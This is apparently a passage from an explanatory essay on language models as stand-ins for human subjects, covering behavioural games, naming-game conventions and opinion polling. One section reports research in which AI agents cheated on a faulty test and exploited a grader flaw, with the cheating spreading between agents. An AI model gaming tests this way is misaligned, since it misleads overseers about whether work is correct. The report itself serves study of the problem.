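- 16 + 20 × P(17) = 20, so P(17) = 20%
- 15 + 20 × P(16) = 20, so P(16) = 25%

These come to 75 per cent, which leaves 25 per cent for 15. A request for 14 would earn only 14 + 20 × 25% = 19, so nobody should go that low.

Arad and Rubinstein had 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory play the game for real money. The last column below shows what each request would earn on average against these students.

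| Request | Steps from 20 | Equilibrium | Students | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 20.0 |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 20.2 |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 20.4 |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 23.0 |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 22.4 |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 16.2 |
| 14 | 6 | 0% | 6% | 14.2 |
| 11 to 13 | 7 to 9 | 0% | 7% | 11.0 to 14.2 |

About three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, and most of them explained their choice using the steps above. Those who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed. The most popular request, 17, was also the most profitable.

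### What the models asked for

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) gave the same instructions to eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama, in 1,000 separate sessions each. None of the models matched the students. The advanced models mostly asked for 19 or 20, except GPT-3.5, whose requests were more scattered than people's. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) later found that GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87 per cent of runs.

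Choosing 19 does not show superior reasoning. It earns hardly more than the safe 20 against the students, and against other copies of GPT-4o it would earn less than 22 shekels, while a request for 18 would earn about 35. Some models also misread the rules. Two versions of Claude 3 treated the bonus as a reward for asking for one shekel more than the other player, so part of the mismatch came from misunderstanding the game, a problem later models may well have overcome.

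Gao and colleagues then tried most of the remedies available at the time.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Instructions to reason step by step, take a deep breath, or treat the task as important | Little effect on the largest models; smaller ones changed but did not become more human |
| Demographic descriptions of 143 real participants | No more variety, no closer match |
| Three worked examples of answers | Requests clustered around the examples |
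| Access to Arad and Rubinstein's paper | Closer, but still clearly different |
| Centaur, a model fine-tuned on data from many psychology experiments | Varied requests, but not in human proportions |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on the students' choices and reasons | No statistically detectable difference |

A model succeeded only when it was trained on the answers and then asked the same question. Lee (2026), one of Gao's co-authors, reports in the talk *Can AI Stand in for Your Consumers* that the fine-tuned model failed on a simple variation of the game.

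Variants of the game are a harder test than the original because people's choices change with the rules. In one of Arad and Rubinstein's variants, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. The equilibrium stays the same, but the share of students asking for 19 rose from 12 to 47 per cent. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their requests at all. In a second variant, every request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels. Arad and Rubinstein's data show that the share of students asking for 17 fell from 32 to 9 per cent in this variant, while the share asking for 19 rose to 40 per cent. Gao and colleagues therefore have a weaker case when they fault two other models for shifting their requests here, on the grounds that people's requests hardly shift.

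### Recalling the textbook

A model may match people because it has read about the experiment. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the instructions of two games. The models succeeded 75 to 100 per cent of the time for the beauty contest, a much older test of the same kind of reasoning, but no model exceeded 2.9 per cent for the 11–20 game. The models also played the 11–20 game badly, whereas earlier studies had found that models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest.

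This is consistent with recall but does not prove it. A model may work out its own move even if it can recite the game's rules. It may also have absorbed the results even if it fails to recite the rules, since, as Lee points out, simple prompting misses much of what a model has memorized.

Recall can also make models choose differently from people, because textbooks give the theoretical answer as well as the human one. In the beauty contest, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is zero, but people choose about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models chose about 18. The models may have reasoned further than people do, or they may have recalled the many explanations of why the answer should be low.

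Manning and Horton avoided the problem by generating games that no one had written about. They varied the range of requests, the bonus and the way the money is divided, which gave 883,320 games. They then drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Their results imply that GPT-4o, without special instructions, predicted these people's choices slightly less well than the equilibrium did, even though people are known to depart from equilibrium play.

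### The wording of the game

Small changes to a prompt can change a model's choices even when the rules stay the same. GPT-4 reasoned fewer steps ahead in the 11–20 game in Chinese than in English. In Mei's ultimatum game, it usually accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician but usually demanded $50 as a legislator. In *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, Lorè and Heydari (2024) presented a one-off prisoner's dilemma as a matter between friends. GPT-4 cooperated, reasoning that it would have no later chance to repair the friendship. In the usual theory, the lack of a later round is a reason to defect.

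The sensitivity has not gone away in newer models, as the effect of adding numerical payoffs in GT-HarmBench showed.

People respond to wording too. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross showed this in 2004 with a prisoner's dilemma that they called the Wall Street Game for some players and the Community Game for others. Among American students, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds in the Community Game, although the payoffs were the same. The researchers had also asked people who knew the players to predict who would cooperate, but these predictions were nearly useless.

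A model that ignored the game's name would therefore be a bad simulation of people. A good simulation would change its choices in the same direction as people when the wording changes, and by about as much, and would keep them the same when people do. Running the Wall Street and Community versions on a model would be a weak test, because the study is famous and the model may have learned its results in training. It would be better to try new names on new participants and compare the model's choices with theirs.

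### Too little variation

An average can hide important differences within a group. Suppose 20 people each have 20 tokens to keep or give away. The average gift is 10 if everyone gives 10, but also if half give everything and half give nothing. In a repeated game the two groups would soon behave differently, because the givers in the divided group would notice that others were giving nothing.

Models tend to resemble the second group. Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices varied much less than people's, though they point out that 30 runs of one chatbot are more like one person answering 30 times than like 30 people. The lack of variation persists when researchers describe a different individual in each prompt. Lee cites work from 2025 in which simulations of particular people varied less than the people themselves in 94 per cent of the outcomes measured.

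One easy solution might be to raise the temperature. Teo tested this with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in 360 combinations of model size, temperature and other settings. One of the games was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver.

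Higher temperatures spread the contributions out, but Teo argues that this only scatters choices around a single level of reasoning, whereas human variety comes from a mixture of people who reason to different depths. The later rounds support this argument. People start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less and less as those who hoped for cooperation lose patience. The models' contributions stayed level or rose, regardless of model size.

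Teo's paper is a working draft that covers one rather old family of models, Qwen 2.5, and not all of its findings hold for other models. Qwen 2.5 did not defect in the last round, although backward induction recommends it. In a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which Teo summarizes, 25 models played 38 games, and they did switch to defection at the end of finite games.

### Training towards agreeable answers

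After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to be helpful and harmless, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Gao and colleagues suspect that this training makes models fairer and more cooperative than the people they are meant to simulate. When asked to explain its high requests in the 11–20 game, Claude 3 Opus wrote that they let the other player gain more. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of why it made a choice. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to loss aversion, yet it did not request less in the variant where going below 19 would not have increased the loss.

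Qwen 2.5 allows a more direct test, because its developers released versions with and without the later training. With other settings held equal, Teo found that the versions without this training gave less in the first round of the public goods game and still gave less in the second half. So the training seems to raise contributions, at least in this family.

Studies disagree about whether models are nicer than people. Of the earlier comparisons tabulated in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), several found models fairer than people, while one found GPT-3.5 close to people and GPT-4 "hyper-rational". According to Teo, studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length keep more for themselves in public goods games. In Affonso's benchmark, cooperation rates differed by a factor of 48 between models. A researcher therefore can't correct for agreeableness by subtracting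 a fixed amount, because the correction would depend on the model, and developers replace models every few months.

### Games are a poor guide to people as well

Even if a model's choices matched people's perfectly, they would only match what people do in a laboratory game. The economists Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that such games may exaggerate how much people care about others. Participants know that a researcher is watching, they play for small sums, they have chosen to take part, and the instructions leave out the context that guides behaviour elsewhere. Levitt and List describe an experiment with dealers in sports cards. When the dealers knew they were being studied, they repaid a generous price with a better card, but they did this much less when they believed they were serving ordinary customers.

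In 2019, Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether people's choices in these games explain how they behave outside them. They had participants play several of the games, gave the same people real opportunities to donate or help, and asked them about their past behaviour. Choices in the games poorly explained both how participants responded to those opportunities and what they reported about their past.

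A simulated dictator game is thus two steps removed from behavior outside the laboratory. If a person's gift in the laboratory is a poor predictor of whether that person gives to charity, a model's reproduction of such gifts is a worse one. This objection applies most to predictions about individuals. A game could still correctly show that, for example, letting players punish each other raises contributions on average, and a model might predict that effect without correctly predicting any single player's choices.

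### The defenders' reply

Manning and Horton accept Gao's result but reject the conclusion. In their view, demographic descriptions fail because age and income are poor predictors of how far ahead someone thinks, so the prompt should specify that instead. They wrote ten prompts, based mostly on level-*k* theory, and ran GPT-4o with each. One prompt, for example, described a player who varies between one, two and three steps of reasoning. A program then found the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the Tel Aviv students' choices. The one-to-three-step prompt received the largest share, 47 per cent, and a prompt that varies from zero to five steps received 34 per cent.

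The mixture reduced the distance between the model's choices and the students' by 89 per cent. But with enough prompts to choose from, some mixture will fit almost any set of choices. Manning and Horton give the example of telling a model to offer between $6 and $9, which could match people perfectly when they divide $20 but would make no sense when they divide $5. They therefore also tried prompts with no theory behind them, such as ones based on historical figures and personality types. Some of these fitted one version of the 11–20 game but failed on others, while the level-*k* mixture carried over to the other versions.

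On the 1,500 new games, the mixture gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as plain GPT-4o did, 1.38 times as much as the equilibrium and 1.48 times as much as a standard mathematical model of levels of reasoning. In other words, where plain GPT-4o gave a choice 10 per cent, the mixture would typically give it about 15. (Both authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic.)

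In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had one model read the records of earlier players and score each player from 0 to 10 on traits taken from the research literature. A second model then played new games using these scores as profiles. The human results became public only after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have recalled them. In public goods games, three-way bargaining and variants of the 11–20 game, a profile with a single well-chosen trait predicted the spread of human outcomes better than no profile or a general-purpose persona. Adding more traits did not clearly help. Profiles made from one type of game helped inconsistently with another, and sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile.

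Other defenders make a more modest claim. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduced overall patterns of human cooperation without personas, and uses them to register predictions about games not yet tested on people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this approach "simulate-then-validate", in which researchers use models to decide which experiments are worth running, then run them on people. A wrong prediction wastes an experiment, but it is not published as a finding about people.

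Lee rejects even this. He compares it to interviewing a parrot to learn about its owner. The parrot may be right, but the only way to find out is to ask the owner, so Lee asks, "Wouldn't you just talk to the owner?" He also asks what the language model contributes once economists have supplied the theory.

Manning and Horton's comparison answers the second question fairly well. The mathematical model used the same theory of levels, but the language model predicted better, presumably because it could apply the theory to unfamiliar rules written in English. Their random sample also answers part of the first question. They asked 4,500 "owners" about 1,500 games, so they can estimate how well the method works on the other 881,820 without asking anyone else. That estimate covers only games generated by the same procedure. Na and colleagues found uneven transfer between public goods games and bargaining,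 which is a reason not to extend the estimate to other types of game. A researcher who changes the type of game has to collect new human data.

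## The naming game: shared conventions in groups of models

Most of the economic games above had two to four players, and researchers compared each choice with what people chose. The naming game has more players, and researchers watch whether the whole group settles on one name. No name is better than another, so the choice is a convention, like which side of the road a country drives on.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of language models play the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025). A program repeatedly draws two agents at random from a group of 24, all running the same model. Each picks a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The program shuffles the list every time, so the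 agents can't agree by always picking the first letter.

Each agent's prompt contains a record of its own last five rounds, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a two-player game and does not mention the group or that the partner changes. Nothing rewards agreement across the whole group.

### Agreement in a few rounds

Flint Ashery and colleagues published how often Llama 3.1 picks each name after a given history in a version of the game with only two names, Q and M. With an empty memory, the model picks M 50.8 per cent of the time. After its first round, it almost always repeats its name if the two players matched and switches to its partner's if they didn't.

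Suppose that four agents start out evenly divided and change partners after the first round.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Chance of playing M in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q (B plays M) | M (D plays Q) | 55% |
| B | M (A plays Q) | Q (C plays M) | 85% |
| C | Q (D plays M) | M (B plays Q) | 55% |
| D | M (C plays Q) | Q (A plays M) | 85% |

(The choices in round 2 are the most likely ones after round 1. All four would occur together about 90 per cent of the time.)

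None of the agents has had a match yet, but the group is no longer evenly balanced. The most likely result in round 3 is three Ms and one Q. There is a 22 per cent chance that all four play M and a 0.5 per cent chance that all four play Q. Once M is ahead, agents that play it usually get a match and repeat it, while those that play Q usually lose points. The lead tends to grow until everyone plays M, although no agent has chosen a name for the group.

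The agents would never agree if they only repeated a name after a match and switched after a mismatch. With two names, mismatched players would just swap, so this group would always have two Ms and two Qs. The balance changes because the model's choice also depends on earlier rounds and on which name its partner used. After two mismatches in a row, Llama 3.1 adopts its partner's latest name 85 per cent of the time if that name is M, but 45 per cent if it is Q.

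### Speed, size and group preferences

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. They measured time in population rounds, each with as many interactions as there are agents. Groups of 24 agreed on a name by round 15, when each agent had played about 30 times. Only Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents agreed in a similar number of population rounds, and groups choosing among 26 names also reached agreement.

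Over many runs, every model's groups favoured certain letters, whereas equivalent names would each have won equally often. Sometimes the individual agents already shared the preference. When the list held the whole alphabet, agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and the group always settled on it. With a list of ten letters that left out A, individual agents running Claude and Llama 2 had no detectable preference, yet their groups still chose some letters more often than others.

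That comparison rests on only 27 runs for Claude and 20 for Llama 2, spread over ten letters. The two-name version gives firmer evidence. The researchers sampled 5,000 or 10,000 first choices per model, enough to detect a preference of one or two percentage points, and found none. In 40 runs per model, the groups still favoured M.

### Overturning a convention

A settled convention can change if some agents never follow it. Flint Ashery and colleagues started groups with one name in every agent's memory, then introduced committed agents that always played the other name.

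If a quarter of the group is committed, about a tenth of the other agents will have met committed partners in at least three of their last five rounds. Some of these agents will switch, and their partners will then see the new name more often. If the share of committed agents is above a critical level, the new name takes over the whole group; otherwise the two names coexist.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3, about one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, a majority, for Llama 2. Estimates from earlier theoretical models ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and an experiment with people found 25 per cent. The name a group favoured was harder to overturn than the other one. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents, so a convention can be unstable even when everyone follows it.

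The two extremes are not directly comparable. The Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five and played in groups of 48 instead of 24. For the other models, the researchers counted only conventions that were overturned within 30 population rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

### Agreement or recall?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such games. An agent that recognizes a coordination game could reproduce what players in published experiments do. Such contamination can inflate a single player's score, but in a group it could also produce something that looks like a new social pattern.

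To test this, they showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would "converge globally". Most models recognized a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful name. The models less reliably predicted that the group would agree, even though the question's wording implied that the game would converge.

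Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the program itself made agreement likely, because its code narrows an agent's list of names after a match. A name that has just succeeded is then more likely to succeed again.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. It helps two partners agree, but different pairs can settle on different names, and the experiment is about how the whole group still comes to agree on one. The rule also treats all names alike, so it can't explain why groups prefer some of them.

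To address the possibility that the models were recalling a known outcome, Flint Ashery and colleagues asked them whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population. In every response, the model took it to be a game between two players. The models that Barrie and Törnberg had questioned recommended permanently keeping the first successful name. If agents did that, pairs that had settled on different names would keep them, and the group would stay divided. Flint Ashery and colleagues also point out that agents replaying a known outcome would have ignored the committed minorities.

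The reply is convincing about the outcome, because Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a textbook to prefer M to Q, or to abandon Q after the whole group had adopted it. It is less convincing about the individual moves, because a model may well have learned from its training data that repeating a successful name is sensible, and that habit contributes to the result. People learn such things too, and Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others do.

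One way to prevent recall is to leave the game out of the prompt. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, used prompts that mention no partner, points or goal. One agent proposes a word, *w*, to another agent, the listener. The model running the listener is given the listener's word list and answers yes or no to "Do we add w to the list?" If the answer is yes, the program deletes every other word from both agents' lists. If the answer is no, it adds *w* to the listener's list unless it is already there, which is roughly the opposite of what the question implies.

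Groups of 150 agents still agreed with all three models tested, except that Phi-3 at the lowest temperature was stuck on about seven words when the simulation ended. Let π be the chance of a yes when the word is already on the list, and φ the chance when it is not. De Nobili and colleagues calculate that a group with two words left moves towards agreement on average if

3π − 2φ − 1 > 0

A perfect listener, which says yes only to words on its list, scores 2, and one that flips a coin scores −0.5. A listener that always says yes scores 0, but a group of such listeners would still agree eventually, because each copies every speaker and random copying leaves a finite group with one word. The experiment therefore shows that agreement does not require recognizing the game, but it also supports the complaint that the program produces much of the agreement.

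A better test would compare two models that differ only in whether they have read about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg say that this kind of claim needs either strict control over the training data or a new game. One suitable pair is now available in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, a model trained only on English text from before 1931, and its modern twin, which has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation in training. *Introducing talkie* calls such vintage models "contamination-free by construction". The naming game dates from the 1990s, although Hume discussed conventions in the eighteenth century.

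If groups of each model reached agreement at similar speeds, memory of the modern literature could not be the main cause. If only the modern groups agreed, the older model might have failed to follow the prompt, so researchers would first have to check that both models can play the game with a single partner. No one seems to have published this experiment yet.

The nearest test so far concerns a different theory, social balance theory, which predicts that groups of three settle into certain patterns of friends and enemies, such as two friends with a common enemy. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reran an experiment in which models had appeared to follow this theory. When the researchers redesigned the experiment so that agents had to infer relationships from conversation and could not easily recognize the theory, the share of balanced outcomes fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent.

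Recognition clearly mattered there. Social balance theory specifies which outcomes to expect, so a model can recall them, but the naming game literature does not specify which letter should win. The result therefore casts more doubt on simulations of famous theories than on evidence that groups prefer Q or M.

### What can emerge among copies?

All 24 agents in a naming game are copies of one model, so they may agree simply because they share a preference. When every agent picks A from the alphabet, for example, interaction adds little. With Q and M, however, the copies start out divided because the program samples their choices at random, and they then diverge further because they have different memories.

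Flint Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from purely local interactions, without any central authority. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a stricter standard, with three tests for whether a pattern is a norm:

1. Behaviour in the group becomes more uniform.
2. The pattern depends on agents being able to reward or punish one another, or did so earlier in the group's history.
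3. Repeated runs under similar conditions can settle on different patterns.

The naming game with 24 agents passes all three, though Anagnou and Salge consider the third result weak because the groups have strong preferences. They also point out that the experimenters gave the models a motive by awarding points for a match. The game shows that models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but not which norms they would form without one.

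A group can develop a preference that no agent shows at the start, when its memory is empty, but that preference still comes from the individual model. With two names and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have 1,365 different memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extracted a model's choice probabilities for each memory and simulated whole groups from the resulting table. The table contains everything needed to predict the group's preference, but no single entry specifies it. The preference is emergent in the same sense as patterns in older agent-based simulations, because predicting it requires working out how the entries interact.

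Telling two players that they are copies of the same model can make them coordinate worse. This happened in a signalling game reported in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), where models described their own arbitrary codes as the only natural ones. If the model had a consistent idea of what was natural, knowing that its partner was a copy should have helped.

### How group size changes the result

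Flint and colleagues used their tables to study four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his". They found that interaction could strengthen or reverse an agent's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. Individual Llama 3.1 agents, for instance, preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more preferred "gay".

The word a group settles on becomes more predictable as the group grows. In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can make either word win, but as groups get larger, chance averages out and the model's small asymmetries decide the outcome. Above a certain size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the same word. This threshold was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

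In a group above the threshold, repeated runs no longer produce different conventions, so the group fails Anagnou and Salge's third test. Whether agreement in the naming game counts as a norm can therefore depend on the number of agents. Flint and colleagues checked their simulations against direct runs of the models, but no one has run 10,000 live models in this game.

The effect of group size depends on the setting. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how strongly agents follow a majority opinion in groups of 20 to 500. This tendency stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew, while the agents' built-in preference for one opinion tended to weaken. Earlier work that De Nobili and colleagues cite found that when agents can see the whole group's choices, they reach agreement only below a critical group size, which varied between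 models.

### When the pattern breaks the rules

Every name in the naming game is a legal move, but Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied behavior that the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed. An honest agent could submit the correct program anyway or report the problem, while a cheating agent wrote code to produce the wrong answer.

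For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code.

Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings about the faulty test, the share in that later round was 12 per cent.

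The comparison between 44 and 2 per cent may exaggerate the influence of neighbours. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will cheat more and have more cheating neighbours. A separate experiment rules out group size as the cause, because only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when they had no earlier submissions to look at. Cheating rose to 14 per cent when agents saw six honest programs fail, even though they had no cheat to copy.

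Other experiments isolated the influence of the checking program by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record marked a teammate's cheat as accepted, 96 per cent of agents cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut this to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

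In the naming game, agents gain points by matching one another. Vaid's agents gained nothing by imitating a neighbour, yet cheating spread among them, so a pattern can spread without any reward for agreement. Neighbours in the silent networks also could not reward or punish each other, so this cheating would fail Anagnou and Salge's second test for a norm. It spread because the checker accepted the forbidden programs and rejected the correct ones, whereas a chess checker rejects illegal moves. When agents working alone were merely told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

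Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also discover a cheat on their own. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The method for exploiting it spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved.

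Cheating depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid did not test Opus 5.5 in a network with models that cheat more readily.

It is also unclear how long the habit lasts. Within a single conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks of 256 agents, none cheated on the second problem.

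## From chess to public opinion: tweets, reviews and surveys

Feldman and Bucchiarone chose chess because they could check the answers, which they could not do for the subjects they wanted to study. When they published the chess results, they were already working with two collections of tweets, one about COVID-19 and one about racism. They were especially interested in face masks, which in the United States had gone from a fringe habit to a widely accepted one and then to a cause of political division. They hoped to trace that change through the beliefs around it, and perhaps to see where it was heading.

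### Polling a model of Twitter

For *Analyzing COVID-19 Tweets with Transformer-based Language Models*, Feldman, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) collected 18.7 million American tweets about the pandemic. They fine-tuned three copies of the smallest GPT-2, the model from the chess experiment, each on the tweets that contained a different keyword.

| Keyword | Tweets | Whose views the researchers took it to represent |
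|---|---|---|
| covid | 7,015,582 | the general public |
| sars-cov-2 | 25,768 | people discussing the science |
| chinavirus | 14,950 | people using an arguably racist term |

They then "polled" each model by giving it the start of a sentence and sampling 1,000 continuations. A program extracted the first noun or adjective from each, and another labelled the whole text positive or negative.

The wording of the prompts affected the answers, as it does in a real poll. When the covid model continued "The pandemic was caused by", the most common nouns were "coronavirus" (31 per cent) and "virus" (11 per cent). After "For the pandemic, we blame", the most common were "Trump" (35 per cent) and "China" (13.5 per cent). The three models differed most on a prompt about Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert. The table shows the share of positive continuations.

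| Model | "Dr. Fauci is a" | "Donald Trump is a" |
|---|---|---|
| chinavirus | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| covid | 33.1% | 28.4% |
| sars-cov-2 | 53.6% | 27.1% |

Feldman and colleagues say they query a model, rather than simply read the tweets, because the tweets often do not contain the question. "For the pandemic, we blame" does not appear once in the 18.7 million tweets, and "The pandemic was caused by" appears six times. A model can combine what many differently worded tweets imply and produce as many answers as a researcher wants.

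More answers from the model add no information about people. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points because a different 1,000 might have answered differently. Sampling GPT-2 another 1,000 times reduces only the uncertainty about GPT-2. The model's percentages also depend on the amount of text rather than the number of people, so someone who tweeted a hundred times influenced the model more than someone who tweeted once.

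Feldman and colleagues did not compare any of these results with a real poll. Their only check against known facts used a different model, GPT-3. They repeatedly asked it which countries were nearest to a given country, and a force-directed layout of its answers roughly reproduced the local geography of about 75 per cent of countries. This is the same kind of test as the chessboard one, and it provides little evidence of how well the Twitter models represent opinions.

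A better check would have been to run the same sentiment program on the real tweets containing "Dr. Fauci is a" or "Donald Trump is a" and compare the results with the models' output. The phrases occur in 427 and 1,423 real tweets respectively, which the researchers considered enough for statistical analysis.

Their comparison of opinion before and during the pandemic is weaker. A general GPT-2 trained before the pandemic produced more positive text about every ethnic group they tested than the three Twitter models did. But the earlier model was also larger and was trained on web pages instead of tweets, so the difference may have nothing to do with the pandemic.

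### Restaurant reviews bring back an answer key

*Polling Latent Opinions* (Feldman, Foulds and colleagues, 2022), the next study, used Yelp reviews, whose ratings of one to five stars serve as a partial answer key. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 reviews of American-style restaurants, each followed by its stars, and had it write 10,000 new ones. Of these, 9,228 were complete enough to use.

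The distribution of star ratings in the generated reviews had a correlation of 99.6 per cent with the distribution on Yelp, compared with 47.9 per cent for GPT-2 without the fine-tuning. The ratings also fitted the text of the reviews. Reviews that a sentiment program labelled positive averaged 4.45 stars in the model's output and 4.44 on Yelp, while those it labelled negative averaged 2.56 in the model's output and 2.29 on Yelp.

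The model then failed on a specific question. When it continued the phrase "No vegetarian options", it wrote mostly favourable reviews. Real reviews containing this phrase are mostly unfavourable, and the correlation between the two distributions of star ratings was minus 63 per cent. Training on equal numbers of reviews for each star rating did not fix this. To get overwhelmingly one-star reviews, the researchers had to use a prompt that called the whole restaurant terrible, the food crap and the staff terrible.

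They solved this by training five models, one for each star rating. The balance of positive and negative text then matched the real reviews with a correlation of 99.97 per cent. But sorting the reviews by stars largely determines that balance in advance, since a model trained only on one-star reviews will produce negative text about almost anything. The equivalent on Twitter would be to sort people by their opinions before polling them. The three Twitter models came close to this, because using the word "chinavirus" already reveals something about a person's politics.

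In the most ambitious test, the researchers removed every review containing "vegetarian options" from the training data, retrained the model, and prompted it to generate three-star reviews beginning with such phrases. They compared the share of positive reviews among the generated reviews with the share among 97 real three-star reviews. They also drew small random samples from the 97 to imitate a researcher who had found only a few relevant reviews.

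| Source | Positive | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The 97 real reviews | 40.25% | – |
| Model trained with the phrase | 40.71% | 1.89% |
| Model trained without the phrase | 37.58% | 3.88% |
| 26 real reviews | 39.38% | 9.16% |
| 18 real reviews | 40.55% | 11.78% |
| 8 real reviews | 39.87% | 20.01% |

(The error combines the gaps in the positive and negative shares, so it is larger than either gap alone.)

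Feldman and colleagues conclude that a model can be more reliable than a search that finds few results, even on a topic missing from its training data. The comparison is fair for someone who has only 26 reviews, but about 200 randomly chosen real reviews are as accurate on average as the model trained without the phrase. Adding more randomly chosen real reviews improves accuracy further, whereas the model's error of nearly three points in the positive share would remain even after it generated a million reviews.

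The test lacks an important baseline, the share of positive reviews among all three-star reviews. If that share is also about 40 per cent, the model could have got the right answer by writing typical three-star reviews, without having learned anything about vegetarians. Removing one phrase also leaves plenty of related text, such as praise for a veggie burger.

### Simulated survey respondents

Other researchers skipped the fine-tuning and asked a general-purpose model to answer as a particular kind of person. The best-known study in favour of this approach is *Out of One, Many*, by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022). They took thousands of participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, and described each to GPT-3 in a short first-person text that covered details such as race, age, ideology, party and church attendance. They then compared GPT-3's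 predicted votes with the votes participants had reported, and called the simulated participants a silicon sample.

The method is meant to correct for the fact that people who write online are not typical of the population. Let *B* be a person's background and *V* a vote for a certain candidate. Then

P(*V*) = Σ P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*), added up over all backgrounds

GPT-3 provides P(*V* | *B*), the chance that someone with a given background votes for the candidate, and the survey provides P(*B*), the share of people with that background. Suppose graduates write 70 per cent of the text but make up 40 per cent of voters, and the candidate is supported by 60 per cent of graduates and 40 per cent of other people. An estimate from the text alone would be 54 per cent support, while weighting each group by its share of voters gives the correct figure of 48 per cent. This method works only if graduates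 who write online vote like graduates who don't.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, survey | Individual votes that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% |

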